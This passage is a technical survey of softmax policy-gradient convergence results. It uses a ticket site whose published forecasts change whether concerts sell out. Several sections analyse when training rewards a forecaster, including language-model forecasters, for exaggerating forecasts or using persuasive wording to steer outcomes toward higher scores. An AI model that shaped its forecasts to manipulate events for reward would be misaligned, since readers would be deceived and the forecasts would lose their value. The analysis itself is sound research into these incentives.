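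With a baseline of 1, every update in this example is zero, so the policy never changes. The baseline doesn't affect which arms are best, but it determines whether the site gives the same forecast almost every time for long stretches or keeps choosing between forecasts with equal probability.

Mei and colleagues point out that when there are also worse arms, the average update favours whichever tied arm is currently more likely to be chosen, and they expect the algorithm to settle on one of the tied arms. Their argument uses exact updates, and it isn't clear that this small effect outweighs the noise of sampled payoffs.

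Exact ties are probably rare in practice. If f(p) = 0.01 + 0.99p, so that one concert in a hundred sells out even when the site publishes 0%, the forecast 0 earns 0.99 and the forecast 1 still earns 1, so the guarantee for a single best arm applies again. But with equal starting probabilities and η equal to this gap of 0.01, the probability of publishing 1 would take about 66,000 concerts to reach 90%.

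### When the payoffs drift

Suppose the concerts move to a much larger hall, and the chance of selling out becomes f(p) = 0.1 + 0.3p instead of 0.3 + 0.5p. With a menu of 0 and 1, the forecast 1 used to earn 0.80 and the forecast 0 earned 0.70. Now 1 earns 0.40 and 0 earns 0.90.

A single change like this doesn't remove the guarantee. The theorem holds for any finite starting logits, so it applies again from the day of the change. But the policy then starts out publishing the wrong forecast, 1.0, almost every time. It stores no estimate of what 1.0 used to score, so the collapse in that score doesn't by itself make 1.0 less likely. To shift away from 1.0, the policy has to publish 0 now and then and receive the higher payoffs.

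For two arms and average updates, the delay is easy to calculate. In the old hall, the difference between the logits grew by 2ηΔπ(1 − π) per round, with Δ = 0.1. In the new hall, it shrinks by the same expression with Δ = 0.5, so it goes back through the same values five times as fast. If the site started from equal probabilities and spent 50,000 concerts in the old hall, it needs 10,000 in the new one to return to equal probabilities. If a learner started from scratch on the day of the move, with η = 0.01, its probability of choosing the right forecast would reach 0.9 after about 1,300 concerts.

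Raising the learning rate doesn't shorten those 10,000 concerts, because the higher rate would also have made the policy more certain in the old hall. A baseline doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the average steps. The longer the payoffs have stayed the same, the longer the policy takes to respond when they change. If the payoffs keep changing, whether from outside causes or because of the forecaster's own past forecasts, there is no fixed best arm to converge to, and the theorem doesn't apply.

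### Learning from large batches

In all these versions, the learner updates after every forecast. Developers of language models often work in stages instead. They let the current model generate many answers, weight or filter them by reward, fine-tune the model on them, and repeat with the new model. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, studied this staged training for softmax bandits, with S gradient steps in each stage. S = 1 gives the ordinary policy gradient.

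If S is very large, each stage ends with every arm's probability multiplied by its mean payoff and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the three lunch places with equal probabilities and payoffs of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, one full stage gives 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17. Repeating this favours the best arm. For smaller S, each stage moves the probabilities only part of the way towards these rescaled values.

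Wang and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the best arm for any fixed S if the best arm is unique, all mean payoffs are positive and η times the largest mean is below 4. The shortfall eventually shrinks at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of gradient steps, and S affects only how long the early phase lasts.

Large stages (large S) can be much faster from a bad start. Suppose there are K ≥ 3 arms and the best one starts with a small probability x. With S = 1, the second-best arm first gains most of the probability while the worse arms' logits fall. Because the sum of the logits is constant, the second-best arm's logit rises far above the others, and the best arm's probability drops to about x^(K−1) before it recovers. The number of steps needed is at least proportional to 1/x^(K−1), so with six arms, halving x multiplies this lower bound by 32. With S proportional to 1/x, the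 number of steps is at most of order (1/x)log(1/x), which slightly more than doubles when x is halved. In simulations with 10 and 100 arms, the ordinary gradient quickly reached the second-best arm and stayed there for a long time, while S = 512 made steady progress to the best arm.

These theorems assume an infinite number of samples in each stage, so the learner gets the exact average update and can't miss an arm by chance. This removes the problem that makes natural policy gradient fail. Suppose the ticket site publishes 1.0 with probability 0.0001 and 0.6 otherwise. In a stage of 10,000 concerts, there is a 37% chance that 1.0 never comes up, and fitting the policy closely to a batch without it would push the probability of 1.0 towards zero. Wang and colleagues leave finite samples to future work.

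Even in the ideal limit, the choice of score affects how fast the algorithm learns. A full stage multiplies the odds of 1.0 against 0.6 by 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05, so 1.0 takes about 180 stages to become as likely as 0.6 if it starts with a probability of 0.0001. If the site first subtracts 0.7 from every payoff, the factor becomes 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67, and this takes only about 18 stages.

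## What difficulties does a long horizon add?

Publishing a forecast and receiving its score involves a single decision. Many learners make a series of decisions in which earlier ones affect later ones, and this is usually modelled as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in one of several states and picks an action, which brings a payoff and sets the probabilities of the next state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the learner tries to maximise the expected total payoff of a run. The horizon is the number of decisions in a run, so a bandit is a Markov decision process with one state and a horizon of 1.

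When a problem has no fixed last step, researchers multiply a payoff k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. They treat 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon, which is 25 steps when γ = 0.96.

In the simplest version of the softmax policy, every action in every state has its own logit, θ(s, a). The gradient is then

∂V/∂θ(s, a) = d(s) π(a|s) A(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The advantage, A(s, a), is the extra total payoff the learner can expect from picking a in state s instead of following its policy there. With one state and one decision, d(s) is 1, γ is 0 and the advantage is r(a) − V, so the formula reduces to the bandit one. With a longer horizon, states that the policy rarely visits get tiny updates, and the value of an action depends on later choices, which also change during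 learning.

### Reaching the payoff

Suppose a run consists of H choices between two options. One option is right each time, a wrong choice ends the run with reward 0, and H right choices in a row give a reward of 1. A uniform policy succeeds on average once in 2 tries at H = 1, once in 1,024 at H = 10 and once in 1,048,576 at H = 20.

If the policy picks the right option with probability q at each step, then V = q^H, and the gradient for each right option's logit is (1 − q)V. Under the uniform policy, this gradient is 0.25 at H = 1 and about 0.0000005 at H = 20. With exact gradients and η = 0.1, the policy needs about 66 updates to reach a 90% success rate at H = 1, and about 1.2 million at H = 20.

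A learner that receives only sampled payoffs learns nothing until its first success, because a payoff of 0 leaves every logit unchanged. At H = 20, the first success takes about a million tries on average. That success raises q from 0.5 to 0.525 at all 20 steps, which makes the next success 2.65 times as likely.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a similar chain with four actions per state, using a policy whose parameters are the action probabilities. If the right action has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient and many of the higher derivatives are no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), although the policy is far from optimal. This is a weakness of policy gradients in particular, since algorithms that deliberately seek out unfamiliar states solve such chains in a number of steps that grows polynomially with H.

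Another remedy is to start runs at random points of the chain. If all 20 steps are equally likely starting points, about one run in 20 succeeds even before any learning, because some runs begin one or two choices from the end. The learner masters the last step first and then the one before it. Many real tasks don't allow this, since nobody can start the learner in a situation it has never reached.

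### What exact gradients guarantee

In their main theorem on softmax policies, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to the optimal policy if the starting distribution gives every state some probability and the learning rate is at most (1 − γ)³/8. They show that the value of every state rises with every update and so approaches a limit, and then derive a contradiction from assuming that some action would still do better than that limit. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and they conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

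In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that the shortfall after t updates is at most a constant divided by t, and that the plain update can't do better than 1/t in the long run. But the constant contains 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is 1 for a single decision and about 244 million for an effective horizon of 25. It also contains 1/c², as in the bandit bound, but here c is the lowest probability of the best action in any state.

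They also showed that some condition on the starting states is necessary in general. Their counterexample is a set of separate bandits, each with its own state that the learner never leaves. If training never starts in one of these states, the gradient for its logits is zero, and the policy there never improves.

For one decision, c is easy to bound. If a bandit policy starts with equal probabilities and follows exact gradients with η = 0.4, the probability of the best arm never falls below 1/K, and the shortfall is at most 5K²/t. On the ticket site's menu of six forecasts, the shortfall would be below 0.01 after 18,000 updates. The equal start matters because the speed of convergence depends on the starting probabilities. In an example with three arms whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, a policy that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94 came close to the optimum within 100 updates.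 With the first two probabilities swapped, it took more than 7,000.

### A process that takes exponentially long

With many decisions, starting from a uniform policy no longer keeps c away from zero. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a process in which gradient ascent is extremely slow even though the starting state distribution and starting policy are both uniform, the gradients are exact and no state has more than three actions.

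The states that matter form a chain, numbered from 1 upwards. In states 1 and 2, the right action pays about 1 and the wrong one about −1. In every later state the learner has three options:

- it can stop and collect about 0.5;
- it can gamble, which also pays about 0.5, a shade less than stopping, but has a small chance of leading towards the state two places down;
- it can continue towards the next state down, for no immediate payoff.

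On the way down, it gets further chances to stop for about 0.5. The best policy always continues and ends up with nearly 1.

Under the uniform policy, however, state 1 is worth 0 on average, because the gains and losses cancel. Continuing towards it is then worth slightly less than stopping, so the gradient lowers the probability of continuing in the higher states, which is correct given the current policy. Once the lower states have improved, continuing becomes the best option, but by then its probability is tiny. In higher states, this probability falls for longer and reaches lower values.

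Li and colleagues prove that if state s − 2 takes T updates to learn, state s takes at least about T^1.5. A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. Suppose that continuing has been the worst option in state s for T updates. Its probability relative to the leading option falls like 1/T, as in a bandit. The three logits sum to zero, so the logit for continuing is then about −½ log T or lower. After state s − 2 has improved, gambling overtakes stopping, and the logit for stopping sinks to about the same level as the logit for continuing. The logits are now about −½ log T for continuing and stopping and log T for gambling, which leaves continuing with a probability of around T^(−1.5). Climbing back from a probability x takes on the order of 1/x updates, so continuing needs about T^1.5 updates to recover.

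Ignoring constant factors, if state 1 takes 1,000 updates, state 3 takes about 32,000, state 5 about 5.6 million and state 7 about 13 billion. The full theorem shows that bringing the average shortfall down to 0.07 takes at least (c₁/η)·|S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) updates, where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. This bound is doubly exponential in the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

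This is a contrived worst case. The theorem needs at least a constant times 1/(1 − γ)⁶ states. Li and colleagues don't report the constant, but even at γ = 0.96 it multiplies a number in the hundreds of millions. The mechanism does carry over to ordinary problems. Each state is like a bandit whose payoffs drift as the learner makes progress in other states. A policy that has become nearly certain responds slowly to such changes, as it did after the ticket site moved to a larger hall, and here this happens in one state after another.

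Natural policy gradient avoids the trap if its gradients are exact. It then gets within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. But with sampled payoffs, it can get stuck on a bad action forever.

Another remedy, entropy regularization, adds a bonus for spreading probability over the actions. Mei and colleagues proved in the 2020 paper that the policy then converges exponentially fast, though to a slightly different target. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) extends this kind of result to policies that don't have a separate logit for every state and action. The standard bound on the loss caused by the shift in target grows in proportion to the effective horizon. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) uses this bound for a wider family of bonuses.

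For a bandit, the target is a softmax of the mean payoffs divided by the bonus strength. At a strength of 0.02, the ticket site would publish its best forecast, 1.0, only 63% of the time. When influence is weak, the same bonus would hide it almost completely, giving the influence-optimal forecast of 0.31 a probability of 50.3% and 0.33 a probability of 49.7%.

### Learning from sampled runs

The theory for long horizons is much weaker when learners see sampled payoffs, as real learners do. In *Small steps no more*, Mei and colleagues warn that their analysis "does not immediately extend to the general RL setting". One obstacle is that the mean payoff of an early action changes whenever the later policy changes. Older results on sampled gradients cover decision processes, but those Mei and colleagues listed in 2023 relied on decaying learning rates, regularization or other methods to control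 the noise. Robertson and colleagues extended the bandit guarantee to finite horizons, again for any constant learning rate. So learning still converges eventually with a finite horizon, and the open question is how long it takes.

*Beyond Stationarity* (Klein, Weissmann and Döring, 2023) gives explicit bounds for a fixed horizon H and compares two ways of training. The usual method updates the policies for all H steps at once. The other trains the policy for the last step first, freezes it, then trains the policy for the step before it, and so on backwards.

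| | All steps at once | Backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Updates needed, exact gradients | H⁵ | H³ |
| Updates needed, sampled gradients | H¹⁰ | H⁷ |
| Runs per update, sampled gradients | H³⁰ | H²⁰ |

The entries show only how the bounds grow with H. Training backwards helps because the later policy no longer changes, so each step becomes a bandit with fixed payoffs (or one such bandit per state). If the policy starts uniform and the gradients are exact, the probability of the best action again never drops below one over the number of actions, so the slow decline in Li and colleagues' chain can't occur. *Structure Matters* (2024) proves the same for problems with a discount factor. Nobody knows a comparable lower limit when all the steps train at once.

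The sampled bounds are a poor guide to practice, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof requires batches large enough to keep the sampled run close to the path that exact gradients would take. For H = 1, the ticket site's six forecasts, an accuracy of 0.01 and a 90% chance of success, the backwards bound gives about 190 billion updates of about 10³⁸ concerts each. The bandit theorems need only one concert per update. A bound this loose at H = 1 can't show how much harder real learning becomes at H = 10.

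### What a single forecast avoids

A problem with one decision has no distant states to reach. The ticket site's uniform policy tries each of its six forecasts about once every six concerts, and each attempt brings a payoff. The learner also never has to divide credit among several decisions.

The difficulty of dividing credit is easiest to see when every reward is easy to reach. Suppose a run has 20 separate choices, and each right one earns a reward of 1. REINFORCE credits the first choice with all the rewards that follow, including those from the 19 choices it did not affect. If the later choices are random, their rewards add a variance of 19/4. Even after subtracting the best constant baseline, the average squared reward is 5, compared with 0.25 for a single choice. Jia and Ouyang's bandit theorem would therefore allow a learning rate for the first choice only one-twentieth as large as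 for a single choice.

Plateaus and small gaps still occur at horizon 1, and a small gap can slow learning more than a long chain does. In the example where a forecast moves the chance of a sell-out only from 30% to 40%, learning to publish 0.31 instead of 0.33 takes about 115 million concerts. A chain with a payoff of 1 would need about 27 correct choices in a row for the first success to take that long on average. So whether the one-shot problem is easier depends on both the number of decisions and how strongly the forecast affects the event.

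### When the forecast comes with an explanation

A forecaster often publishes reasons along with its number, and readers may respond more to the reasons. We can still treat the whole text as one arm, but if a language model builds the text from 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible arms. Klein and colleagues classify language model training as a finite-horizon problem, with one decision per step instead of one per text.

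Treating the 20 choices as a single choice among 1,048,576 arms doesn't make the payoff easier to find, because the chance of a first success in the chain above is about one in a million either way. Learning after that success is slower if each sequence has its own logit. At η = 0.1, one success then raises the winning sequence's probability by only about 10%, whereas with separate logits for each step the sequence becomes 2.65 times as likely. A longer horizon also means more arms, and the bandit bounds get worse as the number of arms grows.

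This objection is strong if only a few rare texts have much influence, but much weaker if persuasion builds up gradually. Suppose the site always publishes a forecast of 100%, so that its payoff is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if not. The explanation involves 20 choices of wording, each between a more and a less persuasive version. Each more persuasive choice raises the chance of a sell-out by one percentage point, from 60% with none to 80% with all 20.

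There are again about a million texts, but the learner doesn't need to try them all, because each choice of wording is a bandit with two arms and a gap of 0.01, and each concert updates all 20. With η = 0.01, the average updates raise the probability of each persuasive version to 90% after about 66,000 concerts, whether there are 20 choices or only one. With a separate logit for each text, most texts would not have come up by then.

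Readers may also respond mostly to the announced probability. If they ignore the reasons, all texts that announce 90% have the same effect, and the learner again has only a few distinct options. The difficulty therefore depends on how often the texts that the policy already writes have some influence, and on whether slightly more persuasive texts earn slightly more reward, not just on the number of possible texts. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies bandits whose arms share parameters, as texts do in a language model.

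### When readers remember past forecasts

Readers may believe a forecaster less after it has been wrong. The present forecast then affects later payoffs through the forecaster's reputation, which is a state.

Suppose the ticket site can publish only 0.6 or 1.0, and fans either believe it or ignore it. When they believe it, the first influence function applies, so 0.6 earns 0.76 on average and 1.0 earns 0.80. When they ignore it, the concert sells out half the time whatever the site publishes, so 0.6 earns 0.74 and 1.0 earns 0.50. Fans stop believing the site if it publishes 1.0 and the concert doesn't sell out, which happens 20% of the time when they believe a forecast of 1.0. While they ignore the site, each concert has a 10% chance of restoring their trust.

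A site that publishes 1.0 when fans trust it and 0.6 otherwise has their trust for a third of all concerts. Its average payoff is (0.80 + 0.74 + 0.74)/3 = 0.76, the same as if it always published 0.6. If trust took longer to return, always publishing the honest 0.6 would have the higher average payoff in the long run, and if trust returned sooner, exaggerating would. In such a process, the policy with the highest total payoff need not publish the influence-optimal forecast each time.

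A gradient bandit algorithm would find neither policy. It credits each forecast only with that forecast's own score, and it doesn't observe whether fans trust its forecasts. While it mostly publishes 0.6, it keeps the fans' trust, so 1.0 scores higher than 0.6 and becomes more likely. If it publishes 1.0 too often, fans mostly ignore it, and 1.0 scores lower. With a small learning rate, the policy should hover where the two forecasts have equal average scores, which happens when it publishes 1.0 for about one concert in 12. Its average score there is about 0.757, slightly below the score from never exaggerating.

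The convergence theorems don't cover payoffs that depend on past choices. To do better, the learner would also need credit for later concerts, and would then have to divide that credit across steps. The one-shot description fits best when a single forecast hardly changes how much readers trust the next, for example because they rarely check old forecasts or because each forecast reaches new readers.

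## Does the guarantee survive when each question is asked only once?

A forecast can be "one-shot" because its payoff is credited to a single decision or because its question is asked only once. The bandit theorems assume a single decision per payoff, but they don't cover questions that are asked only once, because their proofs require the learner to keep retrying arms on the same problem forever.

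Real forecasting questions are usually asked only once. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the standard kind as a yes-or-no question whose answer is not yet known but will be later, such as whether a certain candidate will win an election. Suppose the ticket site forecasts whether a band's farewell concert will sell out, starting with equal probabilities on its six possible forecasts and η = 0.1. If it publishes 1.0 and the concert sells out, the probability of publishing 1.0 rises from 16.7% to 18.1%. The farewell concert happens only once, so anything the site has learned can only help it at other concerts.

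### What has to recur

The usual model for this is the contextual bandit. In each round the learner sees a context, such as a description of the concert, then picks an arm, and the payoff depends on both. If there are only a few types of concert and the learner can tell them apart, it can keep separate logits for each type. Each type is then an ordinary repeated bandit, so the old theorem applies to it.

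That doesn't work if every context is new. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, point out that a learner facing a very large set of contexts will probably never see the same one twice, and that its regret must then grow in proportion to time without further assumptions. They assume that the learner has a finite list of candidate functions, one of which gives the true expected loss for every context and arm. Their algorithm fits a function from the list to past data and adds a bonus to arms that its earlier policies would rarely have picked in the current context. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(T × number of arms × log of the number of candidates). This result is for an algorithm with exploration bonuses, which the gradient bandit lacks.

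The gradient bandit can keep its own guarantee without repeated questions if each arm is a rule that assigns a forecast to every type of question, rather than a single forecast. In each round the learner draws a rule from the same set, applies it to whatever question comes up, and updates that rule's logit. If the questions come at random from a fixed distribution, each rule has a constant mean payoff, and the variation between questions only adds noise.

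If each rule is an arm, the number of arms grows exponentially with the number of question types. With six possible forecasts, two types of question give 36 rules, but 20 types give about 4 × 10¹⁵, which is too many to train a policy with a separate logit for each. A practical policy has to share parameters, so one update changes its behaviour on many questions at once.

### A pool of mixed questions

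A learner that can't tell its questions apart can only use rules that publish the same forecast every time. Suppose that for half the concerts, a forecast of p makes the probability of selling out f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, while the other half sell out 30% of the time whatever the site announces.

| Forecast | Payoff on responsive concerts | Payoff on unresponsive concerts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
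| 0.35 | 0.735 | 0.7875 | 0.76125 |
| 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A policy that can tell the two kinds of concert apart does best by publishing 1.0 for the responsive concerts and 0.3 for the others, which earns 0.795 on average. A policy that can't tell them apart earns 0.7 + 0.35p − 0.5p² on average if it publishes the forecast p for every concert, so its best single forecast is 0.35.

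This learner behaves exactly as if it faced one kind of concert with the average influence function, 0.3 + 0.25p. For a fixed forecast, the mean Brier payoff is linear in the event's probability, so averaging over concerts is the same as averaging over their influence functions. The forecast that comes true on average is 0.4. The learner prefers 0.35, but its payoff there is only 0.00125 higher, so almost no incentive to exaggerate remains, and what remains favours a lower forecast.

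A policy that told the two kinds of concert apart but published only self-fulfilling forecasts, 0.6 and 0.3, would earn 0.775. Telling them apart also lets the policy exaggerate its forecasts for the responsive concerts, which adds another 0.02.

### When forecasts share parameters

A policy can share parameters between arms as well as between questions, and most of the theory is about sharing between arms. In the simplest version, each arm a has a fixed vector of d features, φ(a), and the policy stores d weights. An arm's logit is the dot product of its feature vector and the weights.

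For the ticket site, the only feature could be the forecast itself, so that the logit of p is θp. The single number θ then sets the probabilities of all the forecasts, and a success with 0.8 also makes 1.0 more likely. Going from six forecasts to every whole percentage slows the early rise in mean payoff by a factor of less than two with these logits, whereas it slowed the rise more than twentyfold with separate logits.

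The drawback is that θp can only favour one end of the menu. In the weak-influence example, where the best of the six forecasts is 0.4, no value of θ makes 0.4 the most probable. The policy does best with θ at about −4.5, where it publishes 0 about 60% of the time and 0.4 about 10% of the time, for an average of 0.72 instead of 0.772. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*, by Lin, Mei and colleagues, gives a similar example with three arms. The best arm's features lie halfway between those of the other two, so its logit is always the average of the other two logits and its probability never exceeds one third.

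*Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2023) shows that how accurately a policy's features can reproduce the payoffs does not determine whether the policy learns to choose the best arm. In one example, four arms pay 9, 8, 7 and 6, and each has two features. No weights come close to reproducing the payoffs, yet gradient ascent reaches the best arm from any start. If the second and third arms swap features, the fit is about equally bad, but gradient ascent can end on the arm that pays 8.

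The difference is that some choice of weights ranks the four arms in the right order with the original features, but none does after the swap. Mei and colleagues found that natural policy gradient with exact updates converges to the best arm if and only if the best linear fit to the payoffs gives that arm the highest value. Softmax gradient ascent fails on the swapped example while natural policy gradient succeeds, and another swap reverses these results.

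For the softmax gradient, the right ordering is not enough, even with the second condition that Mei and colleagues added. They found a counterexample to their own theorem, and Lin and colleagues give a stronger condition. Whenever arm i has a higher mean reward than arms j and k, changing the weights to favour i over j must never lower the best arm's logit relative to k's. This means the inner product of φ(i) − φ(j) and φ(best) − φ(k) can't be negative, and it must be positive if i is the best arm or if j and k are the same arm. Separate logits satisfy this condition automatically.

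If the condition holds and no two arms have the same mean payoff, the sampled algorithm converges to the best arm almost surely for any constant learning rate. The proof follows the one for separate logits, but must track differences between pairs of logits because every update changes all of them. When f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, payoffs rise with p, so the ticket site's one-feature policy meets the condition and learns to publish 1.0.

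The convergence rates have the same form as those for separate logits, and they again contain constants that nobody can work out in advance.

Lin and colleagues also ran simulations with six arms and three features, using five problems, three kinds of payoff noise, several learning rates and a million rounds per run. Most runs approached the best arm. They generated the problems to satisfy their conditions, so the results don't show how often real features would satisfy them.

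### A forecaster that stays on the wrong side

With forecasts, the condition fails in a natural case. Suppose that when the forecast is p, the event happens with probability f(p) = 0.06 + 0.9p, which is always within 0.06 of the forecast. If the available forecasts are 0, 0.6 and 1.0, their mean payoffs are 0.94, 0.76 and 0.96. Each forecast has two features, p and p².

With three arms, these two features can produce any choice probabilities that separate logits can, and they can rank the payoffs correctly, but the learner can still get stuck. Suppose it starts with probabilities of about 91% on 0, 8.6% on 0.6 and 0.5% on 1.0. Publishing 0.6 has a low payoff, so the average update lowers the logit of 0.6. The features of 1.0 resemble those of 0.6 more than those of 0, so the update also lowers the logit of 1.0, by about twice as much.

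With exact gradients and a small learning rate, this continues forever, and the policy converges to choosing 0. Lin and colleagues prove that such a bad starting point exists for any three arms with this geometry. With separate logits, the best arm's logit would have risen on average in every round.

The learner loses only 0.02 per forecast by ending on 0, but the event then happens 6% of the time instead of 96%.

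There can be many more traps like this when there are more arms. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) constructs a problem with one context and no payoff noise in which the number of local maxima for a linear softmax policy learning from logged data grows exponentially with the number of arms.

An entropy bonus seems to help. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* proves fast convergence for two broad classes of linear features, but only for exact gradients in infinitely small steps, and the speed depends on the starting policy. In the three-forecast example, a bonus of strength 0.02 would make the target policy put 73% probability on a forecast of 1.0 and 27% on a forecast of 0.

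### When questions share parameters

These results concern a single bandit problem with shared features, except for the entropy result, which covers Markov decision processes. Lin and colleagues leave problems with more than one state to future work. When a softmax policy shares parameters across questions that are always new, theorists often have to analyse a substitute objective. For example, *Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (2026) studies a softmax policy that picks an embedding model (a model that turns text into a list of numbers) for each query, and it bounds a linearised version of regret. The linearised and true versions differ by a factor that can be positive or negative, so the usual convergence argument fails.

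Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, come closer to an answer for payoffs that are either right or wrong. They track the log-odds of success on one question while the learner updates its shared parameters. Each update changes those log-odds by approximately the size of the step times its alignment with the direction that would improve success on that question. If the total alignment grows without limit and the steps are small enough, the probability of success tends to 1, but if the total stays finite, learning on that question can stall permanently.

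Total alignment replaces the endless retrying that the bandit proofs rely on. The forecast for a question that never appears in training can still improve if updates on other questions keep pushing it in a helpful direction.

Their simulation had 100 arms and contexts described by ten numbers, and one set of shared weights produced all the logits. They trained on a pool of 100 contexts and tested on 500 others drawn at random. Performance improved exponentially fast on some test contexts and not at all on others. It improved faster on those whose alignment stayed close to that of the training contexts.

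Learning carries over between real forecasting questions to some extent. *FutureWorld* (2026) is a live environment that trains a language model agent on questions about real events, with the negative Brier loss as the reward. After eight days of training, the agent appeared to forecast better on a fixed set of 500 questions. General accuracy is the easiest improvement to carry over, though, because nearly every question rewards it.

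The mixed pool of concerts shows that influence is different. Suppose a policy chooses only between forecasts of 0.3 and 1.0. It stores two numbers, the logit of 1.0 relative to 0.3 on every concert and an amount added to that logit on responsive concerts. Forecasting 1.0 instead of 0.3 lowers the reward by 0.49 on unresponsive concerts and raises it by only 0.07 on responsive ones, so the unresponsive concerts dominate early learning.

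With η = 0.01 and average updates, the probability of publishing 1.0 on a responsive concert falls from 50% to about 5% before the extra number has grown enough to reverse the decline. The probability reaches 90% after roughly 170,000 concerts. With separate logits for the two kinds of concert, this would take about 38,000. This policy has a feature that marks the responsive concerts perfectly. It would presumably take longer if it first had to learn that feature from the text of the question.

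### What the policy would have to represent

To use its influence on a new question, a policy needs an estimate of how each forecast would affect the event. Research on performative prediction calls this setting outcome performativity. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the outcome as a function of the features of a case and the prediction about it. The influence function then becomes f(x, p), where x describes the question. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) notes that this function may be too complex to learn, or even to represent.

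Detecting some influence is much easier than exploiting it. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. Their formula gives the number of cases per group at which the expected test statistic reaches the threshold for significance.

If the site announced 0 or 1 at random, it would need about 8 concerts per group to have an even chance of detecting the forecast's effect when the forecast moves the chance of selling out from 30% to 80%, and about 175 when it moves the chance from 30% to 40%. Detecting the effect more reliably would take several times as many, but still far fewer than the 115 million concerts the gradient bandit needed to learn to prefer 0.31 to 0.33 under the weaker influence.

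The test assumes that predictions affect every case in the same way. Suppose half the concerts respond as before, and the other half have f(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p, because their fans hate crowds and stay away when the site predicts a full house. Across the whole pool, 55% of concerts sell out whatever the site predicts. The random test detects no effect, however many concerts it includes, and a policy that can't tell the two kinds apart learns to publish 0.55, as it would if its predictions had no influence.

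A policy that knew only that an event responds to forecasts, and not in which direction, would not do much better. The forecast 1.0 earns 0.80 on concerts with eager fans but 0.30 on concerts with people who hate crowds, where the best forecast is 0.525.

When the influence function is a straight line, f = a + bp, with a slope b below one half, the best forecast is

p = (2a − b)/(2 − 4b),

or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. A policy that generalises perfectly would have to infer both a and b from the question. But the two are worth very different amounts. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, a policy that ignores b and publishes 0.3 loses only 0.000125 per question. A forecast that misses the best one by 0.1 loses 0.008, which is 64 times as much, so training mostly rewards better estimates of a.

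If b is one half, publishing 0.3 instead of 1.0 lowers the payoff by 0.07, which is worth learning to avoid. But if b is that large for only one question in a hundred, learning to recognise those questions adds only 0.0007 to the average payoff.

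## Does training reward a forecast for its own influence?

The ticket site's payoffs include the effect of each forecast because the site publishes the forecast before the concert and scores it on that same concert. Training doesn't always include this effect. Some learning rules ignore it even when the forecast has changed the outcome, and most of the language models that researchers train to forecast learn from events that are already over. At the ticket site, the learner moves towards 0.5, 0.6 or 1.0 depending on the learning rule and on whether it trains on concerts that are already over.

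### Two gradients for one forecast

Suppose the site keeps a single forecast p instead of a menu and adjusts it a little after every concert. The payoff is still S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)². In supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, the learner treats the outcome y as fixed and works out how the payoff would have changed if p had been slightly higher. That slope is 2(y − p). Since y averages f(p), the average step follows

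supervised gradient = 2(f(p) − p).

With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, this equals 0.6 − p. It raises forecasts below 0.6, lowers forecasts above 0.6, and is zero at 0.6, the self-fulfilling forecast.

But a higher forecast also sells more tickets, and the supervised gradient leaves that out. The mean payoff is

r(p) = f(p)S(p, 1) + (1 − f(p))S(p, 0),

where p appears inside f as well as inside S. Differentiating with respect to both gives

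r′(p) = 2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)[S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

The bracket is the payoff of forecast p if the concert sells out minus its payoff if it doesn't, which is 2p − 1 for the Brier payoff. The influence term is therefore 0.5 × (2p − 1) = p − 0.5. Adding the supervised gradient, 0.6 − p, gives 0.1 for every p, so the full gradient raises the forecast to 1.0.

At a forecast of 1.0, the supervised gradient is −0.4 and the influence term is 0.5. For forecasts below 0.5, the influence term is negative because a low forecast gets a higher reward when the concert doesn't sell out.

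Let each step be 0.1 times the gradient. A supervised learner that starts at 1.0 gets within 0.01 of 0.6 after about 35 steps. A learner that follows the full gradient from 0.6 adds 0.01 per step and reaches 1.0 after 40 steps.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

These two destinations are the stable and the optimal forecast of performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call the supervised procedure repeated gradient descent, and they prove that it converges to a unique stable model if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. For a single forecast with a Brier payoff, full retraining, where the learner finds the best fit to the latest data before publishing again, converges if the slope of f stays below 1. Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between the stable and the optimal forecast. For the ticket site the bound is 0.5, and the actual distance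 is 0.4.

Those results require averages or large samples. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) extends them to a learner that receives a single outcome per step, as the ticket site does.

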